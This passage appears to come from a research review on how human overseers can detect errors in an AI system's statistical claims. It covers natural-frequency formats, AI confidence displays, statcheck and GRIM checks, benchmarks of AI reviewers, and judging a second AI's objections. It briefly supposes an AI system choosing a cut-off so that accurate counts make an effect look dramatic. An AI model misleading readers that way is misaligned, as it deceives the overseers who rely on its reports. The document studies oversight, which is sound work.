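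The second account fits the other evidence better. Without teaching, 67% of the doctors in the bowel cancer study succeeded with counts, and the average across all studies is only 24%. A score of 87% is typical of people who have just had training. If the gynaecologists had training too, their improvement combines the effects of the teaching and the counts, and only a comparison group taught something else could separate the two. It would be a mistake to expect 87% from readers who are only given a report written in natural frequencies.

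### Two explanations for the effect

Researchers agree that natural frequencies help but disagree about why. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that human minds are suited to counts because people have always learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time. A doctor who tested 1,000 patients and kept a tally of the positive results would end up with the 9 and the 99 without knowing any percentages. They compare the mind to a calculator that does arithmetic correctly but is built for Arabic numerals, so it fails when someone enters Roman ones. This view is called ecological rationality.

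The rival "nested sets" account is that counts help because they make the subsets visible, with the 9 included in the 10 and the 10 included in the 1,000. If that is right, any other format that shows the subsets as clearly should help as much.

Natural frequencies use counts and also show the subsets, so either feature could explain the rise from 4% to 24%. To separate their effects, researchers have to change one feature while keeping the other.

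**Wording.** Girotto and Gonzalez described a single patient's "chances" in whole numbers, such as 3 chances out of 10, and arranged the numbers in subsets. Participants did well, which suggests that they don't need to think of groups of people. Brase then asked participants how they had understood such a text. Those who took the chances as frequencies did better than those who took them as probabilities, although the text and arithmetic were the same. Brase and Hill consider this strong evidence for ecological rationality. But participants chose their own interpretation, and Chapman and Liu suggest that people who think in frequencies may just be more numerate. An experiment that used pictures to lead people towards one interpretation makes that explanation less likely, because the choice of picture affected their scores.

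**Percentages of the whole group.** Claim A could be rewritten as "0.9% of people are ill and test positive, and 10.8% of people test positive". A reader then divides 0.9 by 10.8 and again gets 8.3%. These percentages keep the base rate because they refer to everyone tested. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), the conference version of their meta-analysis, covered 90 effects from 30 papers and found that natural frequencies had a smaller advantage in short problems like this one. Much of the usual advantage therefore seems to come from the simpler calculation, which percentages can also provide.

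Brase found that rows of countable icons helped more than overlapping circles, and that circles with dots inside came in between, as ecological rationality predicts. Sirota and colleagues kept the type of diagram the same and found that more lifelike icons were no better than abstract ones. The findings are compatible, because an abstract icon is as easy to count as a lifelike one.

Sirota and colleagues trained students with diagrams, using frequencies for some and "chance" or "risk" for others. Afterwards, between 64% and 74% of the answers were correct, and the evidence favoured no difference between the wordings over a difference by about five to one. The students apparently learned how the subsets fit together rather than depending on counts.

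A general preference for counts should also show up when people work out a joint probability, the probability that two things are both true. In claim A, the probability that someone is ill and tests positive is 9 in 1,000, or 0.9%. Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024), in *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, asked 335 German students eight joint probability questions each. The students received the figures as either probabilities or counts, in text or in one of four diagrams.

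Whether counts helped depended on how the data were displayed. In the statistical model, using counts instead of percentages multiplied a student's odds of a correct answer by about five in a double tree, but reduced them to about a quarter in a two-by-two table. The number of steps explains both results. In a double tree, the reader can read off the counts but has to multiply percentages. In a table, the percentage that answers the question is printed in one cell, while counts require the reader to combine the count in a cell with the total.

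The results for plain text are harder to interpret. The raw percentage of correct answers was higher for counts, but probabilities did better in the model, which adjusts for differences between students and for the order of the questions. Fenwick and colleagues attribute the advantage of probabilities to the answer already being on display, but the text gave only the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, so students still had to multiply. The scoring may have helped probabilities a little, because an answer in counts had to have both numbers exactly right, while one in probabilities could be slightly off.

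Before this study, Brase and Hill judged that the evidence favoured ecological rationality, partly because its supporters had predicted several of the effects. The joint-probability results weigh against any broad version of that view, since people did better with percentages wherever percentages required fewer steps. The evidence is still consistent with a narrower version, in which counts are easier specifically for reversing a conditional probability.

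Fenwick and colleagues think both camps have paid too little attention to people who succeed with percentages. They propose that people learn a range of methods and choose among them, so natural frequencies are one aid for beginners and not the only way to reach the answer. As evidence, they cite an analysis by Woike and colleagues of more than 10,000 answers to problems stated in percentages. Bayes' rule and five mistaken shortcuts accounted for about 64% of the answers. People whose answers matched Bayes' rule took longer on average and usually said they had used all three figures. But they may not have applied the formula, because imagining 1,000 people and counting them uses the same three figures and gives the same answer.

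Fenwick and colleagues recommend studying what such people do by having trained mathematicians and beginners think aloud while they solve the same problems. They say their own research shows that experts are highly accurate with percentages, but it is not yet published. They also acknowledge that they cannot yet explain how a person chooses one method over another. Weber's students chose the wrong method when they turned easy counts back into difficult percentages.

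## Do natural frequencies help people check an AI's output?

Counts make probability problems easier to solve, and they could also help people check an AI system's output in three ways. An AI system could state its confidence as a count, such as "of 100 answers like this, 72 are right". A developer could use counts to describe how accurate a diagnostic tool is. Or an AI system could restate a statistical conclusion, like claim A, as counts so that a reader can recompute it. Researchers have tested the first use, but a short search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tested whether the other two help people detect an AI system's errors.

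### An AI system's confidence as a count

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people with no training in skin cancer diagnosis to judge 15 skin images. Three showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and 12 showed harmless moles. For each image, participants answered "benign" or "cancer", saw an image-recognition program's answer, and could then change their own. The program was right on 12 of the 15 images. The experiment tested how people decide whether to rely on an AI system, but participants had no statistical text to check.

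Each participant saw one of four displays. "Calibrated" means the researchers had adjusted the program's confidence so that answers given with 72% confidence should be right about 72% of the time. The last column covers cases where the participant was right at first and the program was wrong.

| Display | Example | Did switching to the program's answer follow its confidence? | Switched to wrong advice |
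|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence | – | No (p = 0.62) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 82 | No (p = 0.97) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | 72 | No (p = 0.80) | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated counts | 72 of 100 predicted benign, 51 of those 72 benign | Yes (p < 0.001) | 12 of 21 (57%) |

Only people who saw counts switched more often when the program was more confident. Cao and colleagues analysed each display separately and did not test whether the displays differed. Such a test would probably have found a difference, because the contrast is large, but only about 12 people saw each display. Each person made several decisions, and the researchers describe no adjustment for this, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

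Counts did not visibly protect anyone from wrong advice, though the numbers are too small to settle the matter. Compared with no confidence display, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of counts runs from 18 percentage points fewer switches to wrong advice to 44 points more. (The paper's discussion puts the overall rate of switching to wrong advice at 73%, but its own figures add up to 46 of 86, or 53%.)

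In the published figures, there were 289 cases where the participant was wrong at first and the program was right. Participants switched to the program's answer in 154 of them, also 53%. So when they disagreed with the program, participants as a whole were no more likely to accept its right answers than its wrong ones. Their accuracy still rose from 53% to 67%, because the program was right in most disagreements, but it would have reached 80% if they had always accepted the program's answer.

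Relying on the program's confidence was poor protection against its errors, because its confidence was sometimes high when it was wrong. It classified one melanoma as benign with a raw confidence of 94%, higher than for seven of its 12 correct answers. The share of participants who recognised the cancer fell from 86% before they saw the program's answer to 46% afterwards.

Counts may have had one benefit. When participants and the program made the same mistake, people who saw no confidence figure became 13 points more confident on a 100-point scale, while those who saw counts became 2.5 points less confident. A person who is less sure may be more willing to see a doctor.

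Other research gives little reason to expect a large effect from the format. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which stating confidence as a frequency helped people adjust their trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) found that people predicted outcomes such as exam results slightly better when they saw how uncertain an AI system was. But in a second experiment with 600 people, it made no difference whether a needle or a plot of dots showed the uncertainty. Neither of the paper's experiments put counts into words. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compares percentages, category labels and ordinary language as ways for chatbots to express confidence.

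### What "51 of 72" means

The counts that Cao and colleagues displayed are themselves a statistical claim, and they are wrong. Suppose the program gives each of 100 images a 72% chance of being benign. If it is well calibrated, 72 of them are benign. But to derive the counts, Cao and colleagues assume in an appendix that the program calls only 72 of the 100 benign, and that 72% of those 72 really are. In general, for n images and a confidence of q, they get n × q benign predictions, of which n × q² are correct. For 100 images and a confidence of 72%, the second count is 51.84, which the display gave as 51.

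| | Really benign | Really cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted benign | 51.84 | 20.16 | 72 |
| Predicted cancer | 20.16 | 7.84 | 28 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The totals add up, but the table describes a program that labels images at random. If all 100 images have the same score, a program that chooses the more likely label will mark all 100 benign and be right 72 times. The program in the table labels a random 28 of them cancer and is right only about 60 times.

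A reader who divides 51 by 72 still gets about the right confidence, but one who compares 51 with 100 may conclude that the program is little better than a coin toss.

The mistake may also explain part of the result. For an image with 60% confidence, the display would give the counts 60 and 36, and for an image with 90% confidence it would give 90 and 81. The two images differ by 30 points in the percentage display but by 45 in the second count. Participants may have responded to the program's confidence because squaring exaggerated the differences, rather than because they saw counts. A fairer test would use the sentence "of 100 images with this score, 72 are benign".

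That sentence would be accurate but would not contain natural frequencies in the strict sense. *What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011) defines a natural frequency as a joint frequency of two events, such as the number of women who have cancer and test positive, and distinguishes it from a simple frequency, such as 20 in every 1,000 people who take a drug getting diarrhoea. Simple frequencies don't save the reader any arithmetic, and someone who reads that an answer is 72% likely to be right has nothing to multiply anyway. The 51 in the display looks like a joint frequency, but the reader has no conditional probability to reverse. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for or against natural frequencies.

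The phrase "samples like this" is also unclear. In the appendix, images are alike if the program gives them the same score, but a reader will probably imagine moles that look alike. The researchers checked the calibration on just 50 images. An even spread over their ten confidence bands would put five images in each, so most of the "100 samples" are hypothetical.

The confidence also depends on a base rate that the display leaves out. One in five of the 50 images showed cancer. If the program calls one of them cancer with 72% confidence, it has raised the odds of cancer from 1:4, or 0.25, to 0.72 ÷ 0.28 = 2.57, which is about 10.3 times as high. If only 1% of the moles that people photograph at home are cancers, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:99, or about 0.010, to about 0.104, a probability of 9%. A count such as "72 of 100" would then be badly wrong for those moles.

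### A diagnostic tool's accuracy as counts

Natural frequencies should be more useful for describing how accurate a tool is, because the reader often does need to reverse a conditional probability. The skin program was right on 80% of the images in the experiment, but the counts contain a warning that this percentage hides:

| | Program answered "cancer" | Program answered "benign" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
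| Cancer | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Benign | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 4 | 11 | 15 |

Half of the AI's cancer warnings were false. Fifteen images are too few to estimate how often this would happen in practice, but a high share of false warnings is common when a condition is rare. *Evaluating the Test Characteristics of a Prototype for AI-Assisted Radiographic Detection*, which covers a tool that reads dental X-rays, suggests that some findings may have had low positive predictive values because they were rare among the more than 8,000 teeth.

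Recent experiments on base rates and accuracy have used formats other than natural frequencies. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people decide whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from an AI system. The researchers described how common each disease was in words, because they thought even natural frequencies would require too much mental arithmetic. When the system had learned from data with too many dengue cases, people were worse at judging when to rely on it. The study measured reliance and did not compare words with counts.

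Vicente and Matute (2026) used percentages in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. They told some students that an AI system was 80% correct and others that it was 20% wrong, then had them classify tissue samples with its help. Those told it was 20% wrong were less likely to follow its wrong suggestions, although the two descriptions are equivalent. The samples differed visibly in colour, so students could easily check the advice.

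This result complicates any test of whether counts help. Suppose one group reads "sensitivity 90%, false-positive rate 10%, base rate 1%" and another reads "of 108 people who test positive, 99 are healthy". The second group gets both counts and a prominent reminder of errors, so if it relies on the tool more sensibly, either the counts or the reminder could be the reason. To separate the two, a third group would have to read about the same errors as a percentage, such as "92% of people who test positive are healthy".

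### A conclusion that a reader can recompute

Suppose the AI system in the hospital manager's report had written claim A like this: "Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 99 test positive. So a positive result means a 90% chance of illness."

The manager can now reject the conclusion without working out the correct answer. They only need to notice that 99 healthy people test positive and only 9 ill people do, so the chance that someone who tests positive is ill must be well below half. More people may be able to do this than can calculate the 8.3%. If so, studies of problem solving underestimate how much counts would help a reviewer. But the manager still has to look at the counts instead of skipping to the conclusion, and those studies don't measure whether people do this.

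The order of the counts matters too. In *Bayesian versus diagnostic information in physician-patient communication*, Brose, Binder and colleagues (2023) showed 109 people videos of a doctor explaining test results in counts, and asked them how many people with a positive result had the disease. The doctor divided patients first by disease in some videos, as in the rewritten claim A, and first by test result in others ("130 patients have a suspicious scan, and 20 of those have cancer").

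| Patients divided first by | Correct, no diagram | Correct, with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 10% | 37% |
| Test result | 72% | 61% |

Participants had watched the video only once, so memory may partly explain the 10%. Dividing people by test result made the task much easier because the doctor's words already contained the answer, but this also makes that order less useful for checking. An AI system that had confused sensitivity with positive predictive value could write "of 100 people who test positive, 90 are ill", which would be just as easy to read. To recognise the error, the reader needs the counts of ill and healthy people to compare with the published base rate and test accuracy.

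Other evidence suggests that counts do little to help the public. *Natural Frequencies Do Not Foster Public Understanding of Medical Test Results* reports that they benefit at most a fifth of patients and health service users, and attributes the one more favourable result to how the researchers scored the answers. This evidence is about understanding test results, so a reader who is only looking for a contradiction may do better.

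For claim B ("the drug cuts the risk by 50%"), counts help in a simpler way. "2 of 1,000 people fall ill without the drug and 1 of 1,000 with it" includes the starting risk, which the claim leaves out. These are simple frequencies, so including the starting risk matters more than the format, and "from 0.2% to 0.1%" would be just as informative. Gigerenzer distinguishes simple from natural frequencies when he discusses a 2011 trial which concluded that natural frequencies were not the best way to present a treatment's benefits and harms. In his view, the trial had tested only simple frequencies.

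Asking for counts can also lead an AI system to invent the starting risk. "20 of 100 people fall ill without the drug and 10 of 100 with it" describes the same 50% cut as the trial, but a benefit 100 times as large. A reader should ask where the first count comes from.

Counts can also expose researchers' mistakes. Cao and colleagues write that they set the share of cancers in their experiment at 25%. Readers can tell that this is wrong only because the paper also reports the counts, 3 cancers and 12 benign images, which make the share 3 of 15, or 20%. The 25% is the odds, the number of cancers divided by the number of benign images.

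### A table that is consistent but wrong

Counts expose an error only if something in the text contradicts it. If an AI system applies Bayes' rule correctly to the test in claim A but assumes that 10% of people are ill, when the true figure is 1%, the counts won't reveal the wrong assumption unless the text also gives the true figure.

| | AI system's table | Correct table |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 100 | 10 |
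| Ill people who test positive | 90 | 9 |
| Healthy people | 900 | 990 |
| Healthy people who test positive | 90 | 99 |
| All positive results | 180 | 108 |
| Chance of illness after a positive result | 90 of 180 (50%) | 9 of 108 (8.3%) |

Every sum in the AI system's table is right. The sensitivity is still 90% and the false-positive rate is 10%. A careful reader who repeated the calculation would get 50% again, and might trust the answer more as a result.

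The counts make the assumption explicit, so someone who knows the clinic could dispute "100 of 1,000 people are ill." But the reader needs a better figure to compare it with. The practitioners who overestimated the chance of a urinary tract infection before testing, putting it at 20%, would probably not have objected to 10%.

Sometimes the clinic's own records can show which table is right, even if nobody knows which patients are ill. The AI system's table implies that 18% of people tested will get a positive result, and the correct table implies 10.8%. In 1,000 past tests, a clinic would expect about 108 positive results, give or take 20, which is far from the 180 implied by the AI system's table. With only 100 past tests, the expected numbers are about 11 and 18, and chance could easily hide the difference. The comparison also depends on the sensitivity and false-positive rate being right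 for that clinic.

An experiment could plant claim A's reversed probability in some reports and a wrong base rate in others. Some readers would see each report in percentages, and the rest would see it in counts. We expect counts to help readers find the reversed probability. Counts might not help them find the wrong base rate, or might even make it harder to find, if readers take a table that adds up as proof that the claim is sound.

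### Claims that counts do not fit

An AI system could express a p-value of 0.03 as a count by writing, "If the drug did nothing, about 30 of 1,000 trials like this one would show a difference at least this large." This wording may help a reader see that the figure assumes the drug has no effect. The probability that the drug doesn't work also depends on what proportion of the drugs researchers test are effective.

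Suppose 100 of 1,000 tested drugs work, and trials give a significant result for 80 of those and for 45 of the 900 useless ones. Then 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%, come from useless drugs. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs work and the trials are equally good, useless drugs produce 25 of the 425 significant results, or about 6%. Usually nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, so the counts can help people see why "a 3% chance that the drug does not work" is an error, but not find the right number.

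Counts do not reveal confounding either, unless the reader thinks to ask for separate counts by age or any other factor that might explain the result.

A difference in a continuous measure, such as blood pressure or a test score, can't be expressed as a count of people until someone chooses a cut-off. Suppose untreated patients average 50 points and treated patients average 55, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

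| Patients per 1,000 who score | Untreated | Treated | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60 | 159 | 309 | 94% |
| Above 40 | 841 | 933 | 11% |

Both rows describe the same treatment. An AI system could use the first to make the effect look dramatic while reporting accurate counts, and the reader would have to ask why it chose 60.

### Who should write the counts?

If the AI system writes the counts, the reader has less work but depends on the system to choose and calculate them correctly. Some models have become good at combining probabilities. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 often ignored prior information, while OpenAI's later model o1 followed Bayes' rule almost perfectly. But the format can still cause errors. DeepSeek R1, from the same period, gave a wrong probability for the cat puzzle when Araya told it to use natural frequencies. Even a model that calculates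 perfectly will produce a consistent but wrong table if it starts from the wrong base rate.

Readers who convert percentages into counts themselves get an independent check, but they usually need training to do it. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, gave 577 medical students two problems before and after a one-hour class on this conversion. The students solved the problems but were not asked to look for errors.

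| | Problem in percentages | Problem in counts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the class | 36% correct | 68% correct |
| After the class | 64% correct | 89% correct |

Feufel and colleagues conclude that students should both receive counts and learn to make them. The class seems to have helped about as much as supplying the counts did, but the two problems were not equally hard. In the problem with counts, 500 of 1,000 townspeople sang in a choir, and students had to find the chance that a randomly chosen man was a member. Because half the people were in the choir, a student who ignored the base rate would still get the right answer, 25%. In the problem with percentages, which asked whether a poisonous mushroom was red, ignoring the base rate gives 80%, but the right answer is 50%. The advantage of supplied counts may therefore be smaller than it looks. The study also had no untrained group to show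 how much students improve just by seeing the same problems twice.

Gigerenzer's 2011 article also supports training, since it confirms that the gynaecologists who scored 87% had first learned to make the counts themselves.

The two approaches can be combined. Before reading the AI system's conclusion, the overseer could use local records or a published study to write down how many of 1,000 people in the relevant group are ill. The AI system could then fill in the rest of the table and name its source for the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. If the AI system assumed 100 ill people and the overseer wrote 10, the overseer would see the disagreement in the first row, before anyone had to use Bayes' rule.

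## Can software or a second AI help a person find the errors?

Some statistical errors are contradictions between printed numbers, and an ordinary program can find them by arithmetic. Finding others requires understanding the text, and for those an overseer could ask a second AI system to review the first one's report. Most studies of these tools measure how many errors the tool finds by itself, and few include the person who has to decide which of its objections are right.

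### Recomputing a p-value

Statcheck is a free program that works like a spell checker for significance tests. It converts an article to plain text and searches for results in American Psychological Association (APA) format (Nuijten and Polanin, 2020, *statcheck*). It then recalculates each p-value from the other numbers in the result and compares it with the reported one.

Suppose an AI system compares the average scores of two groups of 15 people and reports "t(28) = 2.20, p = .02". The t statistic is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error, and 28 is the degrees of freedom (30 people minus two). If the groups did not really differ, t would be at least 2.20 above or below zero about 3.6% of the time. The p-value should therefore be .036, and statcheck would flag the .02 as an inconsistency. It would accept .04, which is .036 rounded. If the report said .06, statcheck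 would flag a "gross inconsistency", because .06 is not significant at the usual .05 threshold and .036 is.

A flag can be a false alarm. If the test was one-tailed, .02 would be right, because a one-tailed test counts only differences in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value to .018. Statcheck allows for this if the text contains a term such as "one-tailed", but it does not allow for corrections for multiple testing. A careful analyst who ran three tests might multiply each p-value by three and report .11, which statcheck would flag as a gross inconsistency. A flag also doesn't show which number is wrong. According to the manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, the mistake could equally be in the test statistic or the degrees of freedom.

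The program's developers tested it against hand-checked results in *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). Depending on the settings, it flagged 85.3% to 100% of inconsistent results and passed 96% to 100% of consistent ones. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (Böschen, 2024) cites a reanalysis of the same study by Schmidt that puts the share of inconsistent results flagged at only 52%. According to a summary on the website of EPFL, a Swiss university, statcheck recognised only 60% of the tests in the articles, and the reanalysis counts errors in the other 40% as missed. Multiplying 85.3% by 60% gives 51%, close to Schmidt's figure. The lower figure is more useful to an overseer, because an error in a test the program doesn't recognise does as much harm as one it misjudges.

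In the reanalysis, 60.4% of Statcheck's flags were right, because only about 5% of the tests were inconsistent. Its overall accuracy was 95.9%, barely better than the roughly 95% a person would get by accepting every result. But a person who rechecked 100 flagged tests would find about 60 errors, compared with about five in 100 tests chosen at random.

Böschen shows that statcheck easily misses results. It doesn't recognise a result with a semicolon in place of the comma, square brackets around the degrees of freedom, or an effect size before the p-value. Unrecognised results don't appear in the output, so a list without flags may mean that the program checked very little. Böschen, who has written a competing program, tested statcheck on made-up results, which show that these failures happen but not how often. Nuijten and Polanin's own figures suggest that the failures matter, though. Of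 402 meta-analyses, only 87 contained significance tests in a form the program could read. About 39% of those 87 had at least one inconsistency, and 8% had a gross one. An overseer could improve the coverage by telling the AI system to report its tests in APA format.

A consistent result can still come from a questionable analysis. In the scooter survey, Statcheck would pass both the chi-squared result without Yates' correction (3.22, p = .07) and the one with it (2.41, p = .12).

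### Averages that cannot exist

*The GRIM Test* describes an even simpler check, for averages of whole numbers. Suppose 20 people rate their pain from 1 to 7 in whole numbers, and a report gives the average as 3.47. The ratings would have to add up to 69.4, but whole numbers can't add up to a fraction. A total of 69 gives an average of 3.45, and a total of 70 gives 3.50. The same reasoning exposed the discrepancy in Virk and Liu's percentages.

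The test catches fewer errors as the group grows. With 20 answers, only 20 of the 100 possible endings from .00 to .99 can occur, so an average with a randomly wrong ending fails the test 80% of the time. With 50 answers it fails half the time, and with 100 or more the test can't detect any errors in an average reported to two decimal places.

A correct average can also fail the test. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the average could be 66 ÷ 19, which is 3.47. If each person's score is the average of three questions, there are 60 answers, and 208 ÷ 60 is also 3.47. A reader therefore needs to know how many answers went into an average before calling it wrong. The researchers who devised the test applied it to 260 psychology articles and found only 71 they could check. Of these, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible average, and 16 contained several. Some of the flagged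 averages may have had explanations like these.

Neither tool can check claim A or claim B, because neither claim contains a test statistic or an average. A spreadsheet could apply Bayes' rule to claim A, but somebody would first have to realise that the 90% is supposed to be a positive predictive value and copy out the three figures it depends on. An AI reviewer might do both of these steps.

### How many planted errors AI reviewers find

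In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to plant errors in papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. Each of the 713 altered papers contained one planted error that undermined one of its main claims. The researchers asked five models to list up to ten suspicious passages in each paper, in order of importance.

| Model | Error in first three passages | Error in all ten |
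|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

A person has to read every passage the model picks out. If GPT-5 used all its guesses on 100 papers, the first 300 passages would contain 19 planted errors and the next 700 would contain another 20. Xi and colleagues did not test the models on unaltered papers, so the benchmark does not measure their false-alarm rate.

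The benchmark is also harder than it looks, because it includes only errors that a strong model had already missed once. Before the main test, each of the two models that had planted the errors searched for its own, knowing that there was one to find, and the researchers discarded any it found. GPT-5 found 726 of 1,358 (53%) and Gemini found 1,411 of 2,971 (47%). This filtering puts Gemini at a particular disadvantage, since it had planted, and failed to find, 448 of the final 713 errors. But the scoring is generous, because a model gets credit for choosing the right passage even if it misunderstands the error. FindTheFlaws was built to capture the difference between locating an error and understanding it.

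Errors planted by a machine may differ from those that researchers make. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests models on SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors from 83 published papers whose authors had admitted the mistake and corrected or retracted the paper. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its objections matched a known error. It raised roughly 315 objections, about four per paper, of which about 19 matched. Some of the others may have been errors that nobody had reported, though Son and colleagues' case studies made them think this unlikely.

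Asking an AI to check again helps less than one might hope. On the measure Son and colleagues use for repeated attempts, one run of o3 found 18.4% of the errors and four runs together found 37.8%. If every error had been equally easy to find, four runs would have found about 56% (1 − 0.816⁴), so o3 must miss some errors almost every time.

SPOT provides little evidence about statistical claims, however. Only four of its errors concern statistical reporting, and another 18 are mismatches between values in the text, tables and figures. Most of the rest are faulty equations or duplicated images.

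### Which errors they find

Alharbi (August 2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, compared types of error more directly. The audit used 145 errors planted in 55 conference submissions. A careful reader could detect each error from the paper itself. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, wrote ordinary reviews of the submissions. The table shows how often they noticed three of the eight types of error when given the text without the figures.

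| Type of error | Example | Qwen | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)" | 28% | 67% |
| Altered number | A 2.5-fold speed-up in the abstract, 2.25-fold in the results | 1% | 36% |
| Reversed trend | Accuracy falls in the text but rises in the tables | 0% | 0% |

Each type had about 18 errors on average, so the percentages are imprecise, but the pattern is plausible. Anyone who knows the 0.05 convention can spot the first error within a single sentence. To find the other two, the reviewer has to compare passages that are pages apart.

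Across all types, the models found 12.1% of the errors. Telling them to cross-check the numbers and figures raised this to 22.2%, so an overseer who uses an AI reviewer should tell it what to compare. The models' general verdicts were less useful. They gave clearly rejected papers about 7 out of 10, while human reviewers had given them 3.4. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

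None of these rates comes from the best models available now. FLAWS and SPOT tested models from 2025, and Alharbi's recent audit used two older open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Newer models are better at related calculations. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, reports that GPT-5.2-Thinking scored 95–97% on a set of medical calculations where the best published result had been 74%. But this was a test of problem solving, and a model that calculates well may still object to correct claims, as all six models in *Trust, but Don't Verify* did.

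### Researchers working with an AI system

The best evidence on people and AI working together comes from Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published results in quantitative social science. Some teams worked without AI, some used an AI assistant, and some had to let the AI lead, with as little human guidance as possible. The earlier working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, reports that the human-only teams succeeded as often as the AI-assisted ones, and that both did substantially better than the AI-led teams.

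Reproducing a result means checking the analysis itself, where a reader may find errors that the text conceals. Among people who could already do this, working with an AI assistant did not raise the success rate, and letting the assistant lead lowered it a great deal. The experiment did not test whether an assistant would help a hospital manager who could not reproduce anything alone. The working paper dates from 2025, so the AI systems were from that year or earlier.

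### Software that chooses what doctors check

Software can also search for suspicious cases and leave the judgement to experts. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, using MedCalc-Bench, the set of medical calculations on which GPT-5.2 did so well. Each item has a patient's notes, a question such as what the patient's bleeding-risk score is, and a reference answer. Older OpenAI models had helped to produce the reference answers, many of which were wrong.

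The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro examine all 1,047 test answers five times, and it flagged 279 of them (26.6%) in at least four of the five runs. A separate set of five runs then recalculated every answer without access to the original. Three physicians among the paper's authors worked out their own answers to 50 questions on which the original and recalculated answers were furthest apart, in most cases without seeing either answer.

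The new answers matched the physicians' in 37 of the 50 cases (74%), and the original answers matched in 10 (20%). The researchers picked the worst disagreements, so the error rate among all the original answers is probably closer to 27%, the share that the recalculation put in doubt, than to 80%. At a 27% error rate, 50 questions chosen at random would have included about 14 wrong answers. The selected 50 included 40, so the software helped the physicians find about three times as many errors per hour.

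It also made mistakes of its own. In 13 of the 50 cases the physician disagreed with the new answer, although most of the runs had agreed on it. Five copies of one model are not five independent reviewers, and if the model misreads a scoring rule, all five copies may misread it in the same way. (The physician may have been wrong in some of these cases, since only one looked at each.)

A more serious gap is that physicians see an error only if the software disagrees with the original answer. The software and the original answer agreed on about 600 questions, and the physicians checked none of these. An overseer who uses software this way should also check a random sample of the claims it doesn't flag. If all 60 claims in such a sample are correct, the error rate among unflagged claims is probably below 5%.

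### Can the overseer judge the criticism?

An overseer who can't judge one AI system's claim may still be able to judge a second system's objection to it, because confirming an error is often easier than finding it. Ye and colleagues describe an answer based on an impossible albumin level, apparently because GPT-4 had used the haemoglobin figure instead. Finding that error among a thousand patients' notes is slow, but a doctor who knows where to look can confirm it at once. A second AI system could also object to claim A by writing that 99 healthy people test positive and only 9 ill ones do. The manager can check both numbers by multiplication, without trusting either system.

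Other objections don't help the manager. If the second system points out that the scooter survey's p-value lacks Yates' correction, a person who has never heard of the correction has to trust the system that this matters. An objection that the treated patients were younger is just as hard to assess without the data.

The harm from mistaken objections depends on whether people can tell them from good ones. Suppose 20 of 100 yes-or-no claims are wrong, and a second AI system objects to 12 of the wrong claims and 16 of the correct ones. A manager reverses a claim whenever an objection seems convincing.

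| Valid objections accepted | Invalid objections accepted | Claims right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 76% |
| 90% | 30% | 86% |

In the second row, the manager would have done better without a second opinion. Explanations made both right and wrong advice more persuasive to Khanna's medical students, which gives some reason to fear that outcome. Reading arguments for both answers also did not significantly improve the overall accuracy of Recchia's participants.

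There is very little direct evidence. In the MedCalc-Bench study, one physician read the AI system's criticisms of seven answers and agreed with all seven. That result is statistically compatible with a true rate of agreement as low as 59% for that physician, who was also an expert in the field and had chosen the cases. More importantly, the researchers included no criticisms they knew to be false, so the exercise could not show whether the physician would have rejected one.

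For the main comparison, Ye and colleagues avoided the problem by having physicians calculate their own answers before seeing anyone else's. This protects against a persuasive critic, but only if the overseer can do the calculation. A manager who can't do it could require the second system to quote the two conflicting figures and show the arithmetic. The manager could then send any objection that doesn't fit this form to a statistician.
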